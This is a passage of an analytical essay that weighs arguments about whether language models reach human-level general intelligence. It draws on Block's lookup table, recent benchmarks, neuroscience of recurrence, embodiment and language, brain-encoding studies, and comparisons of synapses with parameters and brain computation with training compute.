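Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) for experimental evidence that the processes differ. In that study, six language models rated 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. NewsGuard, a company whose experts rate news sites by explicit criteria, had rated 1,188 of them reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites but did worse on the reliable ones, of which GPT-4o mini rated 32 per cent unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick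 35 per cent. The models made this error more often with right-leaning sites than with others.

Loru and colleagues then gave models only a site's web address. Gemini's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, dropped just from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. Loru and colleagues suspect that the models draw on associations from training instead of evaluating a site's content. That may be so, but a person who knows newspapers can also judge many of them by name. A Scientific American article about a similar experiment with headlines lists expectations about the source, such as a history of careful reporting, among the steps a human reader goes through.

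The direct comparison with people was much smaller. Fifty participants chose five criteria from a list of six, ranked them, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and then judged the site reliable or unreliable. AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. The published comparison covers 27 Italian-language sites. People and agents both put factual accuracy first. The agents usually ranked openness about ownership in their top three criteria, while people rarely chose it and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

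The agents and the people judged by different standards, but the study gives little reason to think the people judged better. The people's verdicts did not meaningfully agree with NewsGuard's, whereas the agents identified every unreliable site, and professional fact-checkers also look into who owns a site. The agents erred in the other direction by trusting too little, rejecting 77 per cent of the sites that people accepted.

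That last figure also makes the experiment an odd example of similar outputs coming from different processes, because the models and people mostly disagreed about the sites people trusted. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also report that people often withheld firm judgements where the evidence was mixed, while models were confident. But the procedure that Loru and colleagues describe ends in a verdict of reliable or unreliable, with no obvious way to withhold one. The models tested are also more than a year behind the best current ones. Even a perfect demonstration that models judge news differently from people would show that their intelligence is not human-like, but it could still be human-level.

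### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

The claim that process matters also has a purely philosophical defence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation about anything but, he said, had the intelligence of a toaster.

In Block's thought experiment, a huge team of programmers writes out every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. The judge replies, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences. It always has a sensible answer, but the programmers did all the thinking beforehand, including coming up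 with any clever puns it makes.

Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems to be a genius until someone notices the method. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

Block's own figures show that such a machine could not be built. He starts from an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical twenty-word sentences and arbitrarily supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, so the machine would have to store (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, conversations. The observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond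 sensibly. That definition fails if we can coherently describe something that satisfies it without being intelligent.

This reply works against a definition, but Chen and colleagues also make an inference about existing systems, and size matters for that inference. Someone who gets sensible answers from a box on a desk can rule out Block's table as the explanation, because the table wouldn't fit in the box. It wouldn't fit in a language model either. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights. Storing one reply to each of Block's 10<sup>15</sup> sensible sentences would take nearly 6,000 times as many entries as GPT-3 had weights, and would cover only the opening exchange.

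Block also considered a machine with a smaller table. People misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might need only a modest table and some tricks. He had in mind tricks like those in a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Sceptics suspect that a language model is a very large memory with some clever ways of adapting its contents, which is closer to this hybrid than to the full table.

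Block does not rule out intelligent machines. He imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason. His argument excludes one kind of process, the retrieval of replies that someone else thought of. If engineers built a machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems, he would regard its intelligence as its own. Whether a language model is more like Aunt Bertha's recorded answers or more like the Martians depends on how it processes a question, and a thought experiment can't determine that.

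### Knowing where an answer came from

In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses the lookup table against Chen and colleagues. He argues that since the table shows that good outputs aren't enough for intelligence, we have to consider everything we know about their source. When a person without a phone answers a question, we know that a normal human brain produced the answer, which is good reason to think she did something similar to what we would have done. A glance is usually enough to tell that a piece of fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent a long time making convincing imitations. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) also rejects the comparison with other people, arguing that only the human mind is a black box.

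Maudlin is right that the source of an answer is evidence, and that considering it need not reflect bias against machines. But how much the source matters depends on what else could explain the answer. Imitation fruit is a serious possibility only because people know how to make it. For a language model, the obvious alternative explanation is memory, since the answer or something very like it may have been in the training text. Most exams for humans aren't designed for candidates who have memorised a large part of the internet. In a clear case described in The Yale Review, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but its performance fell sharply on later ones.

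Researchers can test whether a model is answering from memory by setting problems whose answers it cannot have stored. Good results on such tests would not be enough for Maudlin, who answered no when another commenter asked whether performance alone could ever persuade him. He said that language models prove an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. We judge Block's table unintelligent because we know it only retrieves, so a separate argument is needed to show that a system that does something else is unintelligent.

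### Problems that no table could contain

There are about 10<sup>60</sup> pairs of thirty-digit numbers, and Earth has only about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms, so no table on Earth could list the product of every pair. Anything that reliably multiplies such numbers must be calculating. But a simple computer program can do this without being generally intelligent. Success on problems too numerous to list in a table is evidence that a system has a method for that kind of problem, but it would need to succeed on many kinds to show general intelligence.

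FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's test of research-level mathematics. Mathematicians wrote the problems specifically for the test, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. When the test launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch AI released a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the problems are now so easy for the best models that the test can no longer distinguish between them.

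It is hard to explain such a score by stored answers, though the model may have seen some of the problems before. Epoch AI disclosed in early 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the original benchmark and could see most of its problems and solutions, with a verbal agreement not to train on them. The test also leaves out a lot of what mathematicians do. Someone else chooses each question and already knows the answer, and a model gets full marks for the right answer without a proof that others could follow. A proof of a previously unproved theorem would be harder to attribute to memory.

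ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can handle unfamiliar situations, which is closer to what Quattrociocchi and colleagues ask for. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark series that Chollet began, puts the system into small game-like environments without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and goal by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

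The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test, passes it observations, keeps a record of events and carries out the model's moves. The foundation's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so its score of 62.7 per cent is the one to use for ranking GPT-6 Astra against others. The 99.9 per cent comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the record, so it is a score for a deployed system rather than for the model alone.

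OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, while the foundation says that it is not claiming the model is AGI. Even the higher score comes from small, self-contained environments, which don't test whether a system can learn unwritten rules from other people, as a new employee must. But the scores are evidence against the view that language models do well only where their training data covered the test, because memory of past answers doesn't explain well how a system succeeds when it must discover the rules as it goes.

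Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, meaning work that takes many dependent steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something close to this with its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-4 a horizon of about three and a half minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. A correction in March then lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

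Models can therefore do much longer pieces of work than they could even in 2025, but nobody can say exactly how long. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and nearly all have a result that can be scored, so the horizon is weak evidence of how well models would handle a long negotiation or run a school for a year. A long horizon also doesn't meet the demand for reliability, because a model fails about half the tasks of that length, but it does count against the blunter claim that models can't keep track of a long task.

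### Uneven abilities

In people, being good at one thing often predicts being good at similar things. According to The Yale Review, AI models break this pattern so often that people have begun to call their intelligence "jagged". In one test problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, regardless of the kiwis' size. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when irrelevant details like this were added to problems. Those models are now old and this weakness may have gone, but no one could have predicted it from their scores on the original problems.

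This unevenness is the best reason to treat a machine's test results differently from a person's. If a law graduate passes the bar exam, her employer can expect her to notice when a client's story contradicts itself, although the exam never tested that. Chen and colleagues are right that we credit strangers with general intelligence after a short conversation, but both inferences rely on how much we already know about humans. A language model's high score in one area is a much weaker guide to how it will do in the next, so each area needs its own tests. Maudlin's point about sources is a good reason to extrapolate less from a machine's successes, but not to dismiss them.

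*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that we should expect such profiles from AI, with superhuman ability in some domains, subhuman ability in others, and surprising errors next to real insight within the same domain. On this view, systems can't be ranked on a single scale of general intelligence. The blog post *Turing cycles* similarly answers Chen and colleagues' question with yes in one sense and no in another, because human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities.

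The uniqueness claim has to be assessed one ability at a time. A few years ago only brains could solve research-level mathematics problems, but that is no longer true. In March 2026 only brains could work out an unfamiliar game in about as few moves as a person needs, but by September at least one model could do it with its developer's own harness. As far as anyone has shown, only brains go on learning from experience for decades, and a model whose weights stay fixed in use has no obvious way to do the same. Chen and colleagues could accept all of this and say that AGI has arrived, because they don't think intelligence needs everything that humans have, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues could still say that it hasn't, because they require reliability across the board. Either way, a sceptic who argues that machines will fail at something because only brains have ever done it now has to name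 the ability and check that this is still true.

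## Which features of the brain intelligence requires

Many sceptics name a feature of the brain rather than an ability. Brains have loops of connections, a body to steer and memories that keep changing. Language models lack these things, so the sceptics conclude that the models must fall short. The reasoning usually takes this form:

1. Humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence.
2. Humans have feature F.
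3. Therefore general intelligence requires F.

The conclusion doesn't follow, just as it didn't with the pigeons and their feathers. We can distinguish what intelligence needs from what humans happen to have only by looking at other cases.

For the brain, the other cases are animals with different nervous systems, people with brain injuries, and machines. Injuries are most informative when an ability survives them, because the ability then can't require the missing piece. An ability that disappears depended on that piece in that brain, but another design might manage without it, just as an electric car runs without a fuel pump. Similarly, a single machine that has the ability without F shows that F isn't required, but a machine without F may fail because it lacks something else.

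Anyone who claims that intelligence requires feature F should also specify whether F is necessary for acquiring intelligence or for using it. Builders of a stone arch need a wooden frame to hold up the stones only until the last one is in place. Similarly, a child could need a feature of the brain to develop intelligence that an adult could use without it.

### Birds and octopuses

Intelligence does not seem to require a neocortex, the six-layered sheet of neurons in mammals that is especially large in humans. Birds have no neocortex, and most of the neurons in their forebrains sit in clusters. But New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and scrub jays that have hidden both worms and nuts go back for the worms only if they hid them recently enough for the worms to be fresh. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams but contains roughly two billion neurons.

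Abilities like these therefore don't require a six-layered sheet, although they may require something that bird and mammal brains share. In 2020 neuroscientists reported that sensory areas in the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls contain repeating, column-like circuits similar to those of the neocortex. This fits Numenta's idea that one repeated circuit produces most of intelligence, but it counts against the idea that only a neocortex can produce it.

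The octopus nervous system differs from a mammal's even more than a crow's does. It has about 500 million neurons, more than half of them in the arms. An octopus can control its arms independently and can learn to open a jar. Crows and octopuses show that tool use and flexible memory don't depend on a mammal's brain layout. But neither animal does algebra, so something about the human cortex could still be necessary for mathematics.

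Crows and octopuses, like humans, have recurrent circuits, bodies, and the ability to learn throughout life, so comparing animals can't show whether intelligence needs any of these features. Most of the evidence has to come from machines.

### Recurrence and internal time

Signals in a brain run in loops, with a neuron's output returning to it through other neurons, so the network's earlier activity affects what it does now. Engineers call a network with such loops recurrent. A decade ago recurrent networks seemed the best way to handle speech and text, but the transformer displaced them after 2017. In The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano describes how little the transformer resembles a brain. It has no recurrent connections, and it marks word order by adding information about position to each token. A recurrent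 network receives only the current input and must carry the past in its own activity, while a transformer has access to the whole text at once.

Transformers also have no internal sense of time. Buonomano gives the example of asking ChatGPT to "Wait 10 seconds before telling me the capital of Canada", which it can't do without running code. A brain can wait this long because its activity keeps changing even without new input, and it can use those changes to judge how much time has passed.

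The best argument that intelligence needs recurrence is that hard problems vary in how many steps they take. Recurrent loops let the same neurons keep working on a problem for as long as necessary, whereas a transformer runs through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. This would seriously limit a model that had to answer at once, but a model using a chain of thought can write an intermediate result, read it back and continue. The text then provides the loop that the network lacks.

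The text also serves as the model's working memory. Software usually keeps the lists of numbers computed for earlier tokens so that the model can use them, through attention, when it processes later ones. These lists depend only on the text, so if they were deleted, running the same text through the model again would restore them.

This loop is much narrower than a brain's. Only the chosen token passes from the last layer back to the first, and a choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information. The loops in a brain involve the activity of millions of neurons. But a model can write thousands of tokens, and they don't fade as a thought does when a person is interrupted.

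A transformer's design is enough for some kinds of abstract reasoning. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) gave 25 people rows of icons that followed a hidden pattern, such as ABCDDCBA, and asked them to choose the missing icon. The people were right 82 per cent of the time, as was Llama-3.3-70B, a transformer whose design is public, when given the same problems in words. Five of the eight open models in the study scored below 40 per cent, and all five were smaller. Size evidently mattered a great deal, but the largest models had no more recurrent connections than the smallest.

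Internal time is harder to replace in tasks where outside events determine when to act, such as catching a ball or taking turns in a conversation. A deployed system can consult a clock, which is enough for boiling an egg but not for catching a ball. For that, a robot would need something closer to what the brain has. A mathematician can work on a proof without it, so internal time looks like a requirement for some abilities rather than for intelligence in general.

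Buonomano contrasts brains with transformers to reject the claim that intelligence requires particular features of the brain. He thinks AI will continue to diverge from neuroscience because there is more than one way to create intelligence. He notes that developers are reconsidering designs with some recurrence, such as Mamba, partly because transformers use so much energy. If those designs succeed, it may be because they are cheaper to run, and they don't closely resemble neural circuits either.

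### A body

The strongest argument that intelligence requires a body is about learning. A baby who pushes a cup off a table learns what her own action causes more directly than she could by watching cups. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, an article from the University of Western Australia, argues that infants learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and that these experiences are the basis for their later abstract reasoning. Fellous and colleagues add that an agent in a changing world gets rewards and punishments that mean something to it, and can build internal models of itself and its surroundings to test plans.

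Chen and colleagues reply that people demand a body only when they are talking about AI. In a passage that a commenter quotes on Daily Nous, they point out that we would call a bodiless alien intelligent if it spoke to us by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Their real-life example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech for much of his life without becoming less intelligent. They conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence.

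Will Conner objects that nobody serious thinks intelligence requires a human body, since many experts call some molluscs intelligent. These experts think a generally intelligent system must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Conner also makes a good point about Hawking, who had a body and pursued his own goals. Hawking was 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness, so his case shows that someone can keep using intelligence with very little movement, but not whether he could have acquired it that way.

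Children with severe forms of spinal muscular atrophy provide better evidence. Many never crawl or walk, but they generally develop normal intelligence, so a child probably doesn't have to move around to learn to reason. But they can still see, hear and feel, and they can get other people to do things for them, so they don't show what a mind without any body would be like.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, accuses Chen and colleagues of changing their definition halfway. They start from a common definition that covers almost all human cognitive tasks, some of which involve controlling a body. By that standard, a disembodied alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. But if general intelligence required motor control, Hawking would have lost it when he lost control of his body, which nobody believes. A definition that requires only "almost all" tasks has to include Hawking,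 and it is hard to see why it should exclude the alien.

The requirement looks weaker still under Fellous and colleagues' definition of an embodied system. Such a system may be physical, biological or simulated, as long as it senses and acts on its surroundings, has a form with physical limits, and keeps its identity over time. A language model that plays an unfamiliar game or repairs a program already meets part of this definition, because it acts, receives the result and tries something else. It has no physical form, and its identity over time is doubtful. So software can supply the plausible part of the requirement, which is feedback from the results of one's own actions.

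Fellous and colleagues think language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and they also suggest that a body may be what turns it into "actual" general intelligence. If the simulated kind could do all the same work, this would be a claim like Searle's about understanding, and no test of performance could settle it. If it could not, it would most likely fail at physical tasks such as plumbing in an old house, where much of what a plumber knows is manual skill that nobody has written down.

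### Learning that continues

A model whose weights stay fixed in use can't keep learning on the job as a person does. Fellous and colleagues report that attempts to make language models learn continually have damaged what they learned in their original training. The same weights help store many things, so changing them to store something new can disturb what they already store. Human brains update their memories every day and consolidate them during sleep, with little harm to older ones.

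Henry Molaison's case shows how much intelligence can survive when a person can barely form new memories. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, a surgeon treating his epilepsy removed most of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to store memories of facts and events, from both sides of his brain. He remembered almost nothing that happened to him in the remaining 55 years of his life, but he scored above average on an intelligence test, did crosswords and held sensible conversations. In a comment on Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who also have severe trouble forming memories. He doesn't think such a deficit means that someone isn't generally intelligent.

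Molaison's case suggests that a mind can go on reasoning after most of its learning has stopped. It doesn't suggest that intelligence can do without learning, because he had 27 years of learning before his surgery, much as a model has its training. He could also still learn some skills. With practice he became better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising.

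He could not live independently, however, and the case for lifelong learning is strongest here. Anyone who starts work in a hospital ward or a courtroom spends months learning things that aren't in any manual. Current systems partly make up for their inability to learn this way by keeping notes. A note can record that a client prefers to talk in the morning, and the model can read it the next day. A note that teaches a novice to spot a faint tumour on a scan is much harder to write. Developers can also train a successor on newer material, but it would still lack experience with the particular clients.

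A system needs some form of continued learning, in its weights or elsewhere, to keep up with a changing world without outside help, but not to solve a hard problem in an afternoon.

### Reasoning without language

Language differs from the other candidates because language models have it in abundance. For centuries people treated it as the mark of a thinking being. *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023) notes that Descartes took the creative use of language as the sign that other people have minds, and describes three responses now that machines produce language too. We can insist that machine language will always differ from ours in some vital respect, accept that machines think as we do, or explain what a machine that uses language well could still lack.

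The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues have found that a set of brain areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, becomes active when people listen to or read sentences. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) summarises their findings that this language network does not respond when people do arithmetic, interpret actions or work out what someone else is thinking. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) describes evidence for a neighbouring network that responds to meaningful sentences and seems to connect the language network with the areas used for more general thinking.

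Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task requires them. Studying people with brain injuries can help answer that. People with severe aphasia, usually caused by a stroke, have lost most of their ability to speak and to understand speech. Some can't use grammar alone to work out who did what to whom in a simple sentence, but they can still subtract 13 from 59, recognize that subtracting 59 from 13 is a different problem, and work through sums with brackets. Others can play chess or work out the likely cause of an event. These cases show that adults don't need language to reason.

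Language could still have been necessary earlier, since nearly everyone with aphasia in these studies grew up with it. It might have built up their reasoning before the stroke and then no longer been needed. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* proposes following children to see how their thinking changes as their language develops. The paper also points out that language models learn pragmatic inference, or working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, although researchers have often assumed that a learner needs this skill before it can learn a language.

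*Language and Thought* (2025) is rightly cautious about what this implies for people. A model that acquires strong powers of inference from language alone shows one possible route. Humans may take a different one, since they seem to learn a good deal about objects, agents and causes before they can speak.

If people can reason without language, perhaps something else can use language without reasoning. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) separates formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language in the world and requires reasoning, factual knowledge and social understanding. A grammatical paragraph is evidence only of formal competence. The aphasia cases show where people do their reasoning, but not what a transformer's layers learn to do, so we can't infer from them that a language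 model has no more than a language network. Finding out whether a model can reason requires testing it on problems where fluency doesn't help, such as the research mathematics and unfamiliar games on which the best models now do well.

### Predicting brain activity from a language model

Some researchers compare brains and models on the inside instead of by what they can do. In an encoding study, they test how well the numbers inside a model predict activity in a brain that is processing the same text. In one widely used data set, nine people read 96 four-sentence passages in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity in thousands of tiny cubes called voxels. The researchers run the same 384 sentences through a model and record its activations, the numbers at one of its layers. For GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, this gives 1,600 numbers per sentence.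 They then look for the weights **w** that best turn those numbers into the response of one voxel:

$$\min_{w}\; \lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here y lists the voxel's responses to some of the sentences, X has a row of model activations for each of those sentences, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. With 1,600 adjustable weights and fewer than 400 sentences, a regression could fit the responses perfectly by chance. The penalty makes this less likely, and researchers also score the result on sentences that they left out of the fitting:

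$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{error using the model}}{\text{error using the average response}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model did no better than guessing the voxel's average response every time.

In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on this data set and two others. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) recount in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* that GPT2-XL did best, and that on one data set it explained all the variation that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. This seemed to support the idea that the brain, like GPT-2, is optimised to predict the next word. Untrained models with random weights also did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer design is itself somewhat brain-like.

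Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found a problem with how earlier studies had chosen their test sentences. Those studies shuffled all the sentences, so the regression was often trained on one sentence in a passage and tested on its neighbour. Successive fMRI images resemble each other whatever a person is reading, because blood flow changes slowly. Feghhi and colleagues built features that contained no language, only which passage an image came from and how close together the images were in time. These features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did.

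They then kept each passage whole, so that none appeared in both the fitting and the test. GPT2-XL now predicted 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in the language network. Low figures are normal for such noisy data, but some very simple features predicted almost as much. The table gives the share of variation predicted in the experiment with 96 passages and in a second one with 72 passages and six people.

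| What the regression used | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| The same, plus word meanings that ignore context | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| All of these and GPT2-XL | 3.2% | 4.5% |

In the second experiment, sentence length, position and fixed word meanings predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. Length and position alone explained essentially everything that the untrained model could predict. An untrained transformer produces similar activations for sentences in similar positions, and when researchers add up its activations over all the words, longer sentences get larger totals. The untrained model's success is therefore not evidence that its design works like a brain.

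Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that data sets with far more recordings from each person might show a larger advantage for language models. Other studies have found some likeness between language models and the brain that simple features may not explain. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared ordinary language models with three transformers trained on other kinds of data. It found that the likeness was specific to human language, but also that information about position was very important. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found consistent predictions in Mandarin, English and French, but could not establish which computation was responsible. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) applied stricter controls,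 and only 67 of 432 results held up. The average gain per participant over simple features was indistinguishable from zero.

Even if the likeness is real, it may not be a likeness in intelligence. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) followed models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training. The models' ability to predict activity in the language network rose with their formal competence and was much less related to their functional competence. The paper's subtitle describes this as models "outgrowing" the human language network. We would expect this result if Fedorenko is right that people do most of their reasoning outside that network. A model's knowledge and reasoning can keep improving without making it more like the language network.

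Researchers have therefore begun to look at other parts of the brain. In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 170 people who were thinking of original uses for everyday objects, such as using a kite as paper to write on. There were too few objects per person for a regression, so the researchers measured how much each person's brain activity differed between every pair of objects, did the same for the model's activations, and checked whether the same pairs differed in both.

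Ismayilzada and colleagues compared models with one brain network before the models began to write. Using the activations for the last token of the prompt, they found that larger models matched the network better (a correlation of 0.55). When they averaged over all tokens instead, they found that models with more original ideas matched it better (0.52). Each correlation was weaker under the other method, so neither is very secure, and both weakened once the models began to write. In the study of icon patterns, Pinier and colleagues call their correlations between models and brain signals moderate, but the average was 0.21, and none was statistically significant.

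A flexible enough method can also create a match between a model and the brain. In *Path to Intelligence*, Ngo, Sun and colleagues (2025) had people press a button when a target changed colour, and gave a language model a written timeline of the same task. They reported that the model's internal states mapped linearly onto brain activity, but part of their map was a neural network with several layers, which can learn far more complicated relationships than a linear map can. The timeline also included when the colour changed, and a network given this information can learn to predict a burst of brain activity shortly afterwards.

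Successfully predicting one system from another shows that they carry some of the same information, but not that they process it in the same way. A household's gas use predicts how many people outside are wearing coats because both depend on the temperature, even though boilers and coats work differently. A poor match with the brain is also no evidence of low intelligence, since human-level intelligence need not be human-like.

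### Seeing people as language models

People may also draw conclusions about human thinking from language models. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) uses the title term for the biased belief that human thinking works like a large language model. Someone might infer, for example, that people do nothing more than predict the next token, because a machine that does this can talk like a person. Capraro thinks the belief could spread because people apply what they know about models to the humans who sound like them, and because words such as "prompting" and "training data" give people a ready way to describe thought. He says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has.

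Capraro accepts that people, like language models, predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, but he objects to treating these partial similarities as a full account of the mind. He worries that a teacher might then accept a fluent answer as proof of understanding, or that a doctor might pay attention to a patient's words and overlook how ill the patient looks.

However, calling the belief biased by definition makes it too easy to dismiss. Brain recordings and behaviour could give someone good reasons to hold it, and the idea that the brain predicts upcoming words is a respectable scientific hypothesis. Severe aphasia is a more serious problem for the belief, because someone who can barely produce or understand a sentence but still plays chess well is not choosing her moves by predicting the next word.

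## Size, energy and learning data compared

A language model might have every feature that intelligence requires and still fall short because it has too few connections, has too little computing power or learns too slowly. People compare models with brains on all three counts, and the most common mistake is to treat two different quantities as the same.

### Synapses and parameters

An adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Estimates of the number of synapses are rougher and mostly lie between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup>. A language model's size is its number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters. If each synapse and each weight counts as one connection, the brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many connections as Kimi K2.

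In 2024, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated the number of synapses in a cat's brain when explaining why he thought a house cat was smarter than the best AI. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes him multiplying a cat's 800 million neurons by 2,000, which gives 1.6 trillion synapses, and calling synapses the equivalent of a model's parameters. GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. If synapses and parameters were equivalent, GPT-4 and a cat's brain would have been about the same size, which tells us little about either because their abilities are so different.

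Synapses and parameters aren't equivalent. A parameter is a single number by which the model multiplies a signal, and it stays the same while the model is in use. Neuroscientists often summarise a synapse by a single number too, as Carlsmith (2020) explains in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. This number, the synaptic weight, is the expected effect of one incoming pulse on the voltage of the receiving neuron. But it changes over various time scales with the recent activity of both neurons, so a synapse can hold some short-term memory as well as long-term learning. Some chemicals can also alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons at once, and some cells exchange electrical signals directly, through junctions that aren't included in a count of chemical synapses.

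Those differences suggest that one synapse is equivalent to more than one parameter, but others suggest the opposite. Synapses are noisy and often fail to pass a pulse on, so the strength of one may hold only a few bits of information, whereas developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits. A transformer also uses the same parameters at every position in a text, while a brain needs separate synapses to detect edges in each part of the visual field. Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse, and the number probably varies from one brain region to another.

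Size wouldn't be a measure of intelligence even if we had a correct way to convert between brain size and model size. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement.

### Twenty years of computation

Carlsmith mainly asked how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough for a computer to match the brain at its cognitive tasks. Each operation, called a FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating the number.

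The method he trusts most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signalling. If the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses and each receives between one pulse every ten seconds and one every second, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> pulses a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to model the effect of each pulse, modelling them all takes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.

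A second method scales up from artificial systems that do roughly what the retina or the visual cortex does. A third starts from the brain's energy supply and uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, to estimate an upper limit on how much computing the brain could be doing. Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are more likely than not to be enough. He put the probability of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10 per cent.

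At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a person's first 20 years, which last about 6.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, come to

$$10^{15} \times 6.3 \times 10^{8} \approx 6 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations.}$$

Pre-training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a standard rule of thumb. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is also the figure Meta published. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. The table divides each of these totals by the brain's.

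| Assumed operations per second in the brain | Total over 20 years | Llama 3.1 405B ÷ brain | Grok 4 ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|---|
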